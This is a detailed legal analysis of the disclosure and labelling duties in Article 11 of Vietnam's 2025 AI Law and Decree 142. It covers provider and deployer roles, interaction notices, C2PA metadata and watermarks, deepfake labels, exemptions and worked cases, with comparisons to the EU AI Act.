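# Labelling and disclosure of AI-generated content under Vietnam's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

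## Where the duties come from and whom they bind

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15, here the AI Law) is the country's general statute on building, selling and using AI systems. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 11 deals with disclosure. It requires businesses to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark or label certain kinds of AI-made content. Decree 142/2026/ND-CP (Decree 142), in force since 1 May 2026, supplies the detail. In the English text of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Article 11 imposes four duties:

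| Clause | Duty | Who bears it | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interaction notice: people can tell that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Any system that interacts directly with people |
| 2 | Machine-readable mark: a signal in the file, such as a watermark, that software can detect | Provider | Audio, images, video |
| 3 | Public notice, when published content could confuse people about real events or persons | Deployer | Text, audio, images, video |
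| 4 | Visible label on deepfakes, meaning content that imitates real people or recreates real events | Deployer | Audio, images, video |

Clause 3 covers text, but clauses 2 and 4 do not. A company whose chatbot writes an essay therefore does not have to put a mark in it, but a firm that publishes the essay may have to give its readers a public notice. Clause 2 covers only content that a system generates, while clauses 3 and 4 also cover content that it edits. Clause 5 requires providers and deployers to keep all this information in place for as long as they supply the system or the content, and clause 6 leaves the form of notices and labels to the government.

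The Article 11 duties probably apply to AI systems of every risk level, though the AI Law is not as clear on this as it should be. Article 11 itself mentions no risk level, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the transparency rules as applying to all AI systems. The doubt arises because the law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and Articles 14 and 15 repeat the duties only for the first two. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate people because they cannot tell that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. The question matters mostly for borderline systems, such as some used for games, film and art. According to the same note, Decree 142 lets these fall outside the medium-risk class, but on the plain wording of clause 2 the pictures they generate still need a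 mark.

### Provider, deployer, user and developer

Article 3 defines each role by what a person or firm does with a system. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name, trademark or brand, regardless of who built it. A deployer uses a system under its control in professional, commercial or service work; personal, non-commercial use does not count. A user is anyone who interacts directly with a system or uses its output. A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system, and has direct control over the technical methods, training data or model parameters. Article 11 places no duty on developers as such.

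Suppose a Vietnamese company sells an image app under its own brand. The app runs on a model that a foreign firm trained, and an advertising agency in Hanoi pays to make campaign pictures with the app.

The Vietnamese company is the provider, so it owes the interaction notice and the machine-readable mark. It cannot pass those duties to the foreign firm that trained the model, because the definition of a provider does not depend on who did the training. Decree 142 takes the same approach to risk classification. According to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*, providers classify AI systems, and a model counts only as a component of a particular system. In practice the company still depends on its supplier, because if the model delivers images without a mark, the company has to add one or negotiate for the supplier to do so.

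The foreign firm is a developer and has no duties under Article 11 for this app. The definitions do not prevent one firm from holding several roles. If the foreign firm also offers an image generator in Vietnam under its own brand, it is the provider of that product. The Vietnamese company also becomes a developer if it fine-tunes the model and controls the result, and a deployer if it uses pictures from its own app in advertising.

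The agency is a deployer, although the definition can be read otherwise. It covers use of a system "under their control" in the translation by the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and "under its authority" in the National Assembly's English text. An agency with a subscription controls only its own use of the model and app. That must be enough, because if the definition required control over the technology itself, clauses 3 and 4 would exclude nearly everyone who publishes AI content with a rented tool.

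The agency will often hand the finished pictures to a client, who publishes them. When content passes through several hands, Decree 142 requires whoever made or edited it to pass on the information needed for a label, and whoever releases it to the public to make the disclosure, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*. So the client has to label the advert. This is sensible but goes a little beyond the statute, because a client that has never used an AI system would not be a deployer under Article 3.

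Someone who makes a picture with the app and posts it for fun is a user and owes neither the public notice nor the visible label. The definition of deployer excludes people whose use is both personal and non-commercial, so a person who earns money from a channel probably cannot rely on the exclusion. Hobbyists still have some duties. Article 7 forbids anyone to erase or falsify mandatory labels, and Article 15 requires users of medium-risk systems to comply with the rules on notices and labelling. Read broadly, Article 15 could require a hobbyist to label a deepfake. It seems to me better to read it narrowly, as requiring users only to leave existing notices and labels alone, because Article 11 assigns the labelling of deepfakes to deployers and hobbyists are not deployers.

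### Foreign firms and excluded uses

Article 2 applies the AI Law to Vietnamese agencies, organisations and individuals, and to foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. "AI activities" means research, development, provision, deployment and use. VGP's translation omits "agencies", but the word is in the original, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) by Quốc hội (the National Assembly), so the law covers ministries that publish AI-made video as well as companies that do.

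A foreign company that offers a chatbot to customers in Vietnam is providing a system there, so it has a provider's duties. The law's application is less clear when a foreign studio makes a deepfake abroad for an audience abroad and the video later circulates in Vietnam. Article 2 bases the law's scope on where the activity takes place and does not mention where its effects occur, so the studio has a fair argument that the law does not apply to it.

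In most labelling cases, the law does not require a foreign provider to have anyone in Vietnam. Under Article 14, only providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in the country, and only those whose systems require certification before use need a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Tilleke & Gibbins note that Decree 142 does not clarify the scope of the representation rule, which leaves it uncertain how the rule applies to cross-border services.

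Article 1 excludes AI activities that serve only national defence, security and cipher work (the state's cryptographic services). If the army and a television station both use a video generator, the law still covers the station's use, because the generator does not serve defence alone.

### The older law and its repeal

An earlier version of the AI Law's duties appeared in Article 44 of the Digital Technology Industry Law (No. 71/2025/QH15), in a chapter on AI. That law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI-generated content labels starting in 2026*, Article 44 required a system that interacted directly with people to tell them it was AI, unless this was obvious. Digital products on an official list of AI-made products had to carry marks that people or detection systems could recognise, but the authorities had yet to draw up the list. Clause 2 of Article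 11 of the AI Law instead covers all AI-generated audio, images and video.

The labelling rule in Article 44 of the Digital Technology Industry Law applied only in January and February 2026. Article 33 of the AI Law repealed it along with the rest of Chapter IV, the older law's AI chapter, and four provisions elsewhere in that law. Article 33 contains no saving clause. Article 35 gives systems already in operation extra time to meet the AI Law's requirements, but does not keep the older requirements in force in the meantime. The repeal did not cover the rest of the Digital Technology Industry Law, including its rules on semiconductors and digital assets. Not all law firm summaries make clear what happened to Article 44. Morrison Foerster, for instance, are right to list the Digital Technology Industry Law among Vietnam's current AI laws, but describing it as regulating AI could suggest that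 its labelling rule is still in force.

### From the October drafts to Decree 142

The wording changed between two drafts dated four days apart in October 2025. The version of 6 October, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) (*dự thảo* means draft), kept the older law's exception for obvious AI. It required machine-readable labelling of text as well as images, audio and video, and made providers responsible for identifying content that imitated real people, objects, places or events. The version of 10 October, also titled Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), kept all of this and also required providers to log that users had been notified. It made provider and deployer jointly liable if they failed to take reasonable technical measures and the content then caused confusion or harm.

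By December the National Assembly had changed most of these draft provisions. The marking duty no longer covered text, which remained only in the public notice requirement. The duty to label deepfakes moved from the provider to the deployer, which makes sense because a toolmaker cannot know whether a customer will keep a picture of a politician private or display it publicly. The Assembly removed objects and places from the definition of what a deepfake imitates, and joint liability from the transparency article. It also replaced that article's exception for obvious AI with the vaguer "unless otherwise prescribed by the law regulations".

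Losing that exception may matter less for chatbots than it seems, because clause 1 of the Vietnamese text requires that users *nhận biết* (recognise or be aware) that they are dealing with AI. If everyone can already tell, the provider can argue that it has met the duty. VGP's translation, which uses "are informed" instead, makes that argument look weaker than it is.

Both drafts covered foreign activity that had effects in Vietnam. The final Article 2 dropped that test, which narrowed the law's scope, but other changes widened it. The National Assembly's draft of 10 October excluded AI for scientific research and did not treat a non-commercial open-source release as providing an AI system. Articles 1 to 3 of the final law contain neither exclusion, so a group that releases a free image generator under its own name appears to count as a provider.

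Clause 2 requires marks "as prescribed by the Government", but the government had not yet issued a decree prescribing them when the AI Law took effect in March. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning data protection regulation* dates the Ministry of Science and Technology's consultation on the decree to 9 February 2026 and the Prime Minister's signature to 30 April. The decree took effect the next day. According to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026), the government did not release the final text until 7 May, six days later.

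Decree 142 widened the marking duty and narrowed the labelling duty. Tilleke & Gibbins describe the marking rule as covering content that AI has modified, which clause 2 does not mention. According to Vietnam Law Magazine, the visible label applies to imitations of people or events that the public could mistake for authentic content, a condition that clause 4 lacks. The decree also exempts some content from labelling, but apparently not obvious AI content, since five US business groups asked the Prime Minister to add that exemption in a letter of 20 May (BSA's *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ*, 2026). They also wanted the labelling duty to fall on whoever posts the content, including ordinary users, instead of on providers and deployers. Under that proposal, the advertising agency would still have to label what it publishes itself, but the person posting for fun, who has no duty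 under the AI Law, would acquire one.

### The European model

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the evident model for these duties. It also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to mark output in machine-readable form, and deployers to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter rule for artistic works so that the label does not spoil them. The two laws differ mainly on text and obvious cases. Unlike Vietnam's marking duty, the EU's covers text. Article 50 waives the interaction notice where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is AI, an exception that Vietnam removed from its drafts. For published text, the EU requires disclosure only where the text informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Clause 3 of Article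 11 covers text on any subject and has no editorial exception, but applies only if the text could confuse people about real events or persons. A newspaper whose editors check an AI-drafted report is therefore exempt from the EU duty but may still owe a notice in Vietnam. Vietnam's duties also started earlier, as Article 50 has applied only since 2 August 2026, five months after the AI Law took effect. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the marking duty to 2 December for generators already on the market by 2 August. That date has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies.

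## What providers must build in: notice of AI and machine-readable marks

### The interaction notice

In VGP's translation, Clause 1 of Article 11 requires a system that interacts directly with people to be "designed to operate in such a way that users are informed" that it is AI. A sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough, because few users read the terms and the sentence would not change how the system operates.

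Decree 142 seems to add little about the interaction notice. Summaries of the decree by Tilleke & Gibbins, VCI Legal (*Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142*, 2026) and Viet An Law (*Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*) mention no set wording, position or timing for the notice. According to Vietnam Law Magazine, the decree requires labels and notices for AI-made content to appear before or when people reach the content. That rule covers what deployers publish, but a provider could sensibly follow it for the interaction notice too.

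The decree's exemption for internal use is a less safe guide because it covers content that stays inside an organisation, while clause 1 covers any system that deals directly with people. Staff who use a company's internal helpdesk bot should therefore still get the notice. None of the three firms mentions an exception for systems that are obviously AI either, so the provider of such a bot still has to rely on the wording of clause 1.

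A bank that puts a customer-service chatbot on its website under its own name is the provider. An opening message telling customers that they are chatting with an AI assistant would meet the duty at the start. But clause 5 requires the bank to keep that information available for as long as it provides the service, and an opening message soon scrolls out of sight. A permanent line at the top of the chat window is safer. The window should also show when a human employee takes over and when the chatbot resumes. Giving the chatbot a human first name and a photograph, with no such line, would be a clear breach. The chatbot's written replies need no machine-readable mark because they are text.

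A voice agent on the telephone can't display a notice that it is AI, so it has to give the notice aloud. The person who answers should hear it before the agent asks for anything. If that person hands the phone to someone else, the agent should repeat it.

Unlike the chatbot, the voice agent also raises a problem with marking. Its speech is AI-generated audio, and clause 2 has no exception for live sound, so on a plain reading the speech needs a machine-readable mark as well. A telephone call transmits sound rather than a file, so metadata can't be attached to it. Only a watermark in the sound itself could reach the other end, and it would have to survive the call's compression. The bank could attach metadata to its own recording, but the call itself would remain unmarked. It is unclear whether the ministry would expect more.

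### Which marks count

Law firms describe the accepted techniques differently. VCI Legal lists digital watermarks, fingerprints or equivalent technical solutions, while Tilleke & Gibbins lists metadata, digital signatures or other ways of verifying provenance. Both lists are open-ended, so the decree apparently leaves the choice of technique to the provider.

Fingerprints fit the statute least well. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the features of an image or recording. The provider keeps the code in a database and adds nothing to the file. Anyone with access to the database can later check whether a suspect file produces a similar code. Clause 2 requires providers to ensure that the content "is marked", so a provider that relies on fingerprints alone risks breaching it, even if the decree names fingerprints.

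Both firms say the duty covers edited content, so a tool that swaps faces in a video must mark the result. It is less clear whether a tool that only sharpens photographs must do the same. The decree exempts technical edits that improve quality without changing the nature or context of the content, but Viet An Law apply this exemption to the deployer's duty to label. Tilleke & Gibbins mention it after describing both duties and do not say which it limits. Until the ministry clarifies this, the cautious course is to mark sharpened photographs too.

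The bigger gap is that none of the firms reports a standard for how well a mark must survive ordinary handling. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires marking methods to be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. A Vietnamese provider that attaches an easily lost metadata tag seems to comply as long as the tag is there when the file reaches the user. The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for issuing technical guidance on notices and labels, but Vietnam Law Magazine reports that the guidance cannot add obligations to those in the decree, so a minimum durability standard would probably need an amendment.

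In a May letter to the Prime Minister, which BSA published, five US business groups asked the government to treat the C2PA standard for signed metadata, and equally effective methods, as meeting the law. They also asked for marking requirements that take account of each firm's technical and financial capacity. Accepting C2PA would at least give providers a clear standard to build to. The case for scaling requirements by capacity is weaker, because free software for writing C2PA metadata already exists and a small company's image generator can mislead people as easily as a large one's.

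### Signed metadata on the C2PA standard

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. Its standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. Take the Vietnamese company with the image app from the previous section. When its app generates a picture, the process runs as follows:

1. The app writes down statements about the picture, including that an AI model created it and which software was involved.
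2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with the company's private key and attaches a certificate in which an outside authority vouches for the company's identity.
4. It stores the signed manifest in the image file.

Anyone with C2PA software can check the result. The software recomputes the hash from the image and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signature, and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted authorities. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the file keeps a history of these edits.

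A valid manifest shows that the company signed these statements and that the image data has not changed since, but the statements themselves could still be false. A missing manifest does not show that a picture is a real photograph, since most real photographs have none and metadata is easy to lose.

### Watermarks in pixels and sound

A watermark is a signal in the content itself. In a simple version, a secret key determines a pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. The generator adds this pattern to the picture at a strength of, say, one brightness level out of 256, which is too faint to see.

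Software with the same key looks for the mark by subtracting the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplying the result by that pixel's pattern value, and averaging the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. If brightness has a standard deviation (σ) of 50 levels and the picture has a million pixels (N), the average is typically within about 0.05 of zero (σ/√N = 50/1,000). In a marked picture, the average is near 1, twenty times as far from zero.

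With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a billion and would still nearly always find a mark that had lost half its strength. A lower threshold would catch fainter marks but raise more false alarms.

The same arithmetic works for sound, with samples of the recording in place of pixels. The detector has far fewer values to average in a one-second clip at 16,000 samples a second than in a million-pixel picture, so the random error is about eight times as large. A voice agent's short answers are therefore harder to identify than a long monologue.

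Cropping and resizing make this simple version harder to detect because the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. Newer systems such as Google's SynthID train two neural networks together, one to embed the mark and one to detect it, so that they can learn signals that remain detectable after such changes. Marking at scale is clearly feasible. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reports that Google had already watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

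Anyone can read a C2PA manifest with public software, but reading a watermark usually requires the provider's own detector. When Gowal and colleagues described Google's checking service, only trusted testers could use it, though Google later let people check images in its Gemini app. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a requirement that providers in Vietnam offer a detector. A watermark that only its provider can read would arguably still be machine-readable, but a newspaper or social network in Hanoi could not use it to identify AI-generated content.

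Some global providers may go further than Vietnam requires. According to Báo Tin Tức's *Dấu vết vô hình của AI* (2026), Anthropic has put an invisible watermark on all Claude output worldwide since August 2026. If that includes text, the watermarking goes beyond what clause 2 requires.

### From generation to screenshot

The difference between the two methods matters most once a picture leaves the app. For example, a user might generate a street scene and upload it to a social network, which compresses it again. Someone else might then post a screenshot of it elsewhere.

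| Stage | Signed C2PA metadata | Watermark in the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The app saves the picture | Present and valid | Full strength |
| The network accepts the upload | Lost if the network strips metadata, as many do | Unaffected |
| The network recompresses the picture | If still attached, no longer matches the image data, unless the network signs a new manifest | Weaker, usually detectable |
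| Someone takes a screenshot | Gone, because the device creates a new file | Often detectable, less so if the picture is small or cropped |

The methods work best together. The C2PA standard allows a watermark to carry an identifier that points to a copy of the manifest in an online database. Software that finds the watermark in a screenshot can then retrieve the full signed manifest. Vietnam's rules appear to allow but not require this combination.

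Even if a provider marks a file correctly, viewers may not learn that it is AI-generated unless the platform tells them. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post (2025) uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried C2PA metadata, to eight major platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and it did so in the video's description. The test used one video, more than a year ago, and platforms may have improved since. It also measured only what viewers saw, so it doesn't show whether the other platforms deleted the metadata or ignored it.

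Audio watermarks can fail when a recording is altered. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (Wen et al., 2025) reproduced nine watermarking schemes and tested them on three public datasets, using 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations. These included ordinary signal processing, physical distortion and processing by AI. No scheme withstood all of them, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that a recording is genuine. The test was demanding, since a scheme could pass most configurations and still fail overall, and many of the distortions represented deliberate attacks. The result does not mean that a normal upload or telephone call would remove a watermark.

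### Medium-risk systems and notification

How closely the ministry supervises a system also depends on whether people may fail to recognise it as AI. Many chatbots and image generators could fall into the medium-risk class, which Article 9 of the AI Law reserves for systems that people may not recognise as AI. A system is medium-risk if it falls within Article 9 of Decree 142 and is not on the Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems. Article 6 of the decree, reproduced in Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, makes the provider legally responsible for the accuracy of its classification.

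The list of high-risk systems came late, in Decision 33/2026. Báo Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) reported on 2 July that Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng had signed the decision. It took effect on 15 August and covers six sectors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Since Article 6 defines high-risk systems by reference to the list, the high-risk class was presumably empty from May until then, so a misleading chatbot in any sector could be medium-risk at most during that period.

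The decree excludes several kinds of system from the medium-risk class. Viet An Law mention tools that only support technical editing, without creating new content or altering the subject's identity, and systems that neither interact with the public nor supply it with content, even through third parties. An advertising agency's in-house image generator therefore does not qualify for this second exclusion if a client publishes the pictures. Tilleke & Gibbins also list office-support tools, certain back-end systems and the creative uses described in the previous section.

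Before a medium-risk system goes into use, its provider must prepare a classification dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. Tilleke & Gibbins explain that the dossier describes the system's purpose, its operating setting, the people it affects, its main input data and the provider's measures against risk. Providers generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. If the system uses personal data, an impact assessment under the data protection rules can replace the dossier or form part of it.

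Notification is a declaration by the provider, who does not have to wait for approval. The provider fills in a form on a national AI portal or, according to VCI Legal, sends the information automatically from its own software. The portal then issues an identification code. The ministry also offers an optional electronic tool for classifying systems, according to VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026). Systems used for the internal work of Communist Party bodies and political organisations do not have to appear on the portal, nor do those on the state-secret, defence and security lists.

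Viet An Law reports that providers of systems already running before 1 March 2026 had until the end of June to file a notice and a compliance plan on the portal. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that the portal had not launched and that the ministry had announced no formal alternative. New systems had no transition period, and the US business groups asked for one of 18 to 24 months.

Under Article 10 of the AI Law, the authorities also monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random sampling or assessments by independent organisations. They check low-risk systems only after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it. If they find a dishonest declaration, they can order the provider to reclassify the system or suspend its use.

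Providers therefore have good reason to want a low-risk classification, and they can base an argument for it on the definition of medium risk. A system is medium-risk because people may not recognise AI, yet Article 11 already requires the provider to help them recognise it. In their letter, BSA and the other groups asked the government to confirm that medium-risk systems, such as generative AI, can count as low-risk once they meet the transparency, marking and labelling duties. They argued that this would encourage compliance and keep the burden proportionate. The government does not appear to have replied publicly.

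The request is reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, because the person who might be confused is in the conversation and a clear notice there removes most of the risk. It is much less convincing for an image generator, whose pictures reach people who have never seen the app and may arrive as screenshots without metadata. Random sampling is one of the few ways the ministry can find out whether a provider's marks work, and under the groups' proposal a provider could avoid it by declaring that it had marked its output.

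## What deployers must tell the public: notices and deepfake labels

Deployers must notify the public under clause 3 when content could confuse people about real events or persons, and must visibly label content under clause 4 when it imitates a real person or recreates a real event.

Suppose a property developer publishes an AI-generated photograph of buyers queuing outside its sales office, but the buyers are invented and there was no queue. The developer must give a public notice, since people could believe the queue was real. No visible label is needed because the picture imitates no real person and recreates no real event. If the developer adds a convincing imitation of a famous footballer, it must provide both a notice and a label. One clear line on the picture would probably satisfy both duties, since Decree 142 sets the same tests for notices and labels.

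The decree also requires a public notice in more cases than clause 3 does. Vietnam Law Magazine and Viet An Law report that deployers must give notice when people could be confused about the origin of content, as well as about events or persons. Clause 3 does not mention origin, and clause 6 only directs the government to regulate the forms of notices and labels, so a deployer could argue that the addition goes beyond what the law allows. Few deployers will want to test that argument when they can comply by adding one line of text.

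Article 18, clause 2 of the decree requires the visible label, according to Viet An Law. It is less clear whether the label is required only when people could mistake the content for the real thing. Vietnam Law Magazine includes that condition, but its wording could also mean that the condition applies only to recreated events. Viet An Law and VCI Legal omit the condition. VCI Legal adds that the disclosure duties applied from 1 May with no grace period, so a deployer using an older generator should not count on the extra time that Article 35 of the AI Law gives existing systems.

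### Form and placement

Under the decree, notices and labels must be clear, easy to understand and easy to recognise. People must be able to see or hear them before or as they reach the content. A deployer may not design a label that hides the nature of the content or makes it harder to recognise, and the label must not seriously obstruct the content.

Within those limits, the decree lets deployers choose the format, as MLex reported when the final text came out. They can put the label on the content itself, in a title, caption or description, or on the platform's interface. They can also use a spoken announcement or another suitable method. A label in a permitted place must still pass the other tests. For example, a label at the bottom of a description that viewers have to tap to open is not easy to recognise.

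Captions are also lost when someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere. According to *AI-Generated Content Labeling*, a regional overview by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, South Korean guidelines let a service label content through its interface while the content stays inside the service, but a file that users download or share must carry the label itself. The summaries of Decree 142 mention no such rule. A Vietnamese deployer that expects people to repost its video would still do well to put the label in the picture.

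An earlier text was much more specific about format. LuatVietnam's *Phụ lục III-2 Danh mục miễn trừ và quy cách gắn nhãn* (2026), apparently a draft annex on exemptions and label formats, dates from early March, two months before the final decree. It set out different formats for different media:

| Medium | Label in the March draft |
|---|---|
| News | Prominent, on the frame or directly under the headline, and easy to notice on a phone |
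| Short video and social media | The platform's own label feature, a caption or description, or a symbol in the corner |
| Still images | A mark in the corner or a line in the description, plus metadata where possible |
| Audio | A spoken notice or distinctive sound at the start, plus an icon or text on the player if there is one |

The draft let deployers omit the spoken notice from music and other artistic audio if it would spoil the performance, provided they used metadata or a label on the player instead. It also required labels to be accessible to disabled people, for example through screen readers or subtitles. The draft is not binding, but it gives deployers a reasonable idea of what officials had in mind.

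The Ministry of Science and Technology's technical guidance cannot add obligations, so a deployer that departs from it should still be in compliance if its label meets the decree's own tests. For example, the ministry could recommend a minimum label size or duration but could not impose one through guidance. BowerGroupAsia reports that an Indian draft of October 2025 would have set such a minimum, requiring labels to cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. The final Indian rules dropped the figure and require a "clear and prominent" label.

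Films, art and other creative works get a lighter rule. Clause 4 requires that the label not get in the way of showing or enjoying the work, and the decree allows it in the opening, the title sequence, the end credits, a description or accompanying material. End credits come after the audience has watched the film, so allowing the label there must be an exception to the rule on timing. The label is still compulsory, so a film that recreates a dead actor's face has to disclose this somewhere.

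Neither the AI Law's definitions nor the summaries of the decree explain what counts as a creative work. Advertisers would be unwise to rely on the lighter rule for such works, even though adverts are creative in the ordinary sense. An advert with a cloned celebrity works partly because viewers believe the celebrity took part, and a disclosure that comes afterwards does little to correct that belief.

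### What is exempt

Vietnam Law Magazine lists four exemptions:

- technical edits that only improve the quality of audio, images or video and leave their nature and context unchanged;
- spelling and grammar correction, summary, paraphrase and translation that keep the meaning of a text;
- content that an organisation uses only internally and does not distribute to the public;
- content from research, development or testing in a controlled environment that nobody releases to the public.

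Viet An Law describes these as exemptions from the visible label. The exemptions must also cover the public notice, because the visible label never applies to text, so an exemption for translation would otherwise have no effect.

The exemptions for quality edits and text processing depend on the result, not on what the tool is called. A noise-removal tool that smooths away the writing on a protester's placard has changed the context of the photograph, and a translation that turns "suspected" into "convicted" has changed the meaning. Summaries are harder to judge because every summary leaves something out. Vietnam Law Magazine says the meaning must be unchanged, while Viet An Law says the text need only avoid distorting the original. The second version is more workable. Under it, a summary of a company's results could leave out the names of its directors, but not the fact that it made a loss.

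A deployer that loses an exemption owes a notice only if the content could confuse people about events, persons or origin. A clumsy translation of a recipe, for example, may change the meaning without creating a risk of such confusion.

The March draft exempted small cosmetic edits, such as removing red eyes or minor background objects, or smoothing skin so long as the person remained recognisable. It also exempted films, games and entertainment whose setting made clear they were fictional. Neither exemption appears in the summaries of the final decree. Removing red eyes probably still counts as a quality edit, but removing an object is riskier because the photograph no longer shows what was in front of the camera.

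### Six cases

The table assumes that a business, not a private person posting for fun, publishes each item in Vietnam.

| Content | Public notice | Visible label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph after AI noise removal | No | No | The edit improves quality and leaves the nature and context unchanged |
| An article that AI translated | No | No | Translation is exempt if it keeps the meaning, and text never needs a visible label |
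| A cloned singer's voice in an advertisement | Yes | Yes | It imitates a real voice, and listeners could think that the singer recorded it |
| A realistic recreation of a real flood | Yes | Yes | It recreates a real event, and viewers could take it for footage |
| A cartoon with invented characters | No | No | It imitates no real person or event, and nobody would take it for a recording |
| An AI-written product review | Yes | No | Readers could think that a customer wrote it, but it is text |

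The singer's consent does not affect the duty to label, because clause 4 has no exception for consent. A contract may entitle the brand to use her voice, but listeners need the label just as much when she has been paid.

An insurance company that shows an invented flood in an unnamed town does not have to add a visible label, because the scene recreates no real event. It would still have to give a public notice if the scene looked like news footage. A television station that recreated a real flood in a bulletin would also have to follow the separate labelling rule for the press in Decree 237/2026, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *AI-generated press content must be labelled under new rules*.

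A cartoon of a real politician is a harder case, because it imitates a real person's appearance, which is enough to require a label under the literal wording of clause 4. If the decree requires a label only where people could mistake the content for authentic material, an obvious caricature does not need one. That is the better result, because the label's purpose under clause 4 is to distinguish the content from what is real. But if the cartoon uses a convincing clone of the politician's voice, the audio needs a label regardless of how the politician is drawn.

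Under clause 3 alone, the shop could argue that it need not disclose that AI wrote the product review, because the review describes a real product and mentions no real person or event. That argument is weak if the review describes a purchase that never happened, but more plausible if the text only praises the product. The decree also counts confusion about origin, so the shop has to tell readers that AI wrote the review. If a real customer wrote the review and the shop used AI only to correct the spelling, the text exemption applies.

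### Content made in stages

An advert with a cloned voice shows how the decree divides duties among the parties that handle the same content. A studio in Ho Chi Minh City films a soft drink advert and uses a voice-cloning tool to make a well-known singer appear to sing the jingle. The brand approves the video and uploads it to its social media page.

The tool's provider should already have put a machine-readable mark in the audio. The studio then has to give the brand the information it needs. The summaries of the decree do not specify the form or contents of this information, but the brand needs to know at least that the voice is synthetic, whose voice it imitates, and whether AI also made or changed the pictures. A written statement sent with the file would give both firms a record. The studio could also build the label into the video so that the brand would not have to add it later.

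The brand releases the advert, so it has to disclose. A line such as "AI-generated imitation of the singer's voice", on screen from the first second and large enough to read on a phone, should meet the tests. A radio version needs a spoken notice.

The platform would normally have no duty to label the advert, since the brand, not the platform, is using it to reach the public. The brand can use the platform's own AI label, because the decree allows labels on an interface, but it should check that viewers can see the label. The platform's position changes if it edits the advert. For example, if it automatically dubs the jingle into English in the singer's cloned voice and shows the result to users, it has made and released new AI content.

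If the studio says nothing about the voice, it has failed in its own duty. It is less clear whether the brand has also broken the rules. According to Vietnam Law Magazine, whoever releases content discloses "based on the information received", which suggests that a brand with no reason for suspicion has a defence. That defence would be weak if the brand had paid for a licence to clone the singer's voice or knew she had never come to the studio.

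The studio might wrongly tell the brand that AI only cleaned up a real recording. That would make the advert exempt if it were true, so the brand could reasonably publish it without a label. But if the singer then complains that she never recorded the jingle, the brand can no longer rely on the studio's statement. Its duty under clause 5 continues while the advert is online, so it should add a label or take the advert down. A sensible contract would require the studio to disclose its use of AI, correct any mistake at once and pay the cost of replacing the advert.

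### The dispute over visible labels

The business groups that sent the May letter to the Prime Minister, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the software industry's BSA, objected to making visible labels compulsory and asked the government to accept hidden watermarks and signed metadata instead. They argued, according to BSA's text of the letter, that hidden marks last longer, are harder to tamper with and do not spoil creative work, while visible labels are easy to remove or cover. They also warned of "label fatigue", where people stop noticing labels they see everywhere.

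The groups are right that visible labels are easy to remove, since anyone can crop a corner or cut the first few seconds of a clip. But a screenshot removes the C2PA metadata they favour just as easily. Their claim about durability is much stronger for watermarks.

The larger problem is that viewers learn nothing from a hidden mark unless software reads it and shows them the result, which most platforms in the Washington Post's test did not do. The AI Law already requires hidden marks under clause 2, so the deepfake label would add nothing if the same mark could satisfy clause 4. The government probably could not grant the request by amending the decree, because the law itself requires a "clearly recognizable label" in clause 4. South Korea generally lets firms choose between labels for people and machine-readable marks, but for deepfakes it accepts only labels that people can see or hear,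 according to BowerGroupAsia.

Experiments give visible labels only limited support. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation* (2024). Compared with no label, an "AI-generated" label made participants rate a news headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it. The effect was a third the size of that of a "false" label, and it appeared even when the headline was true or a human had written it.

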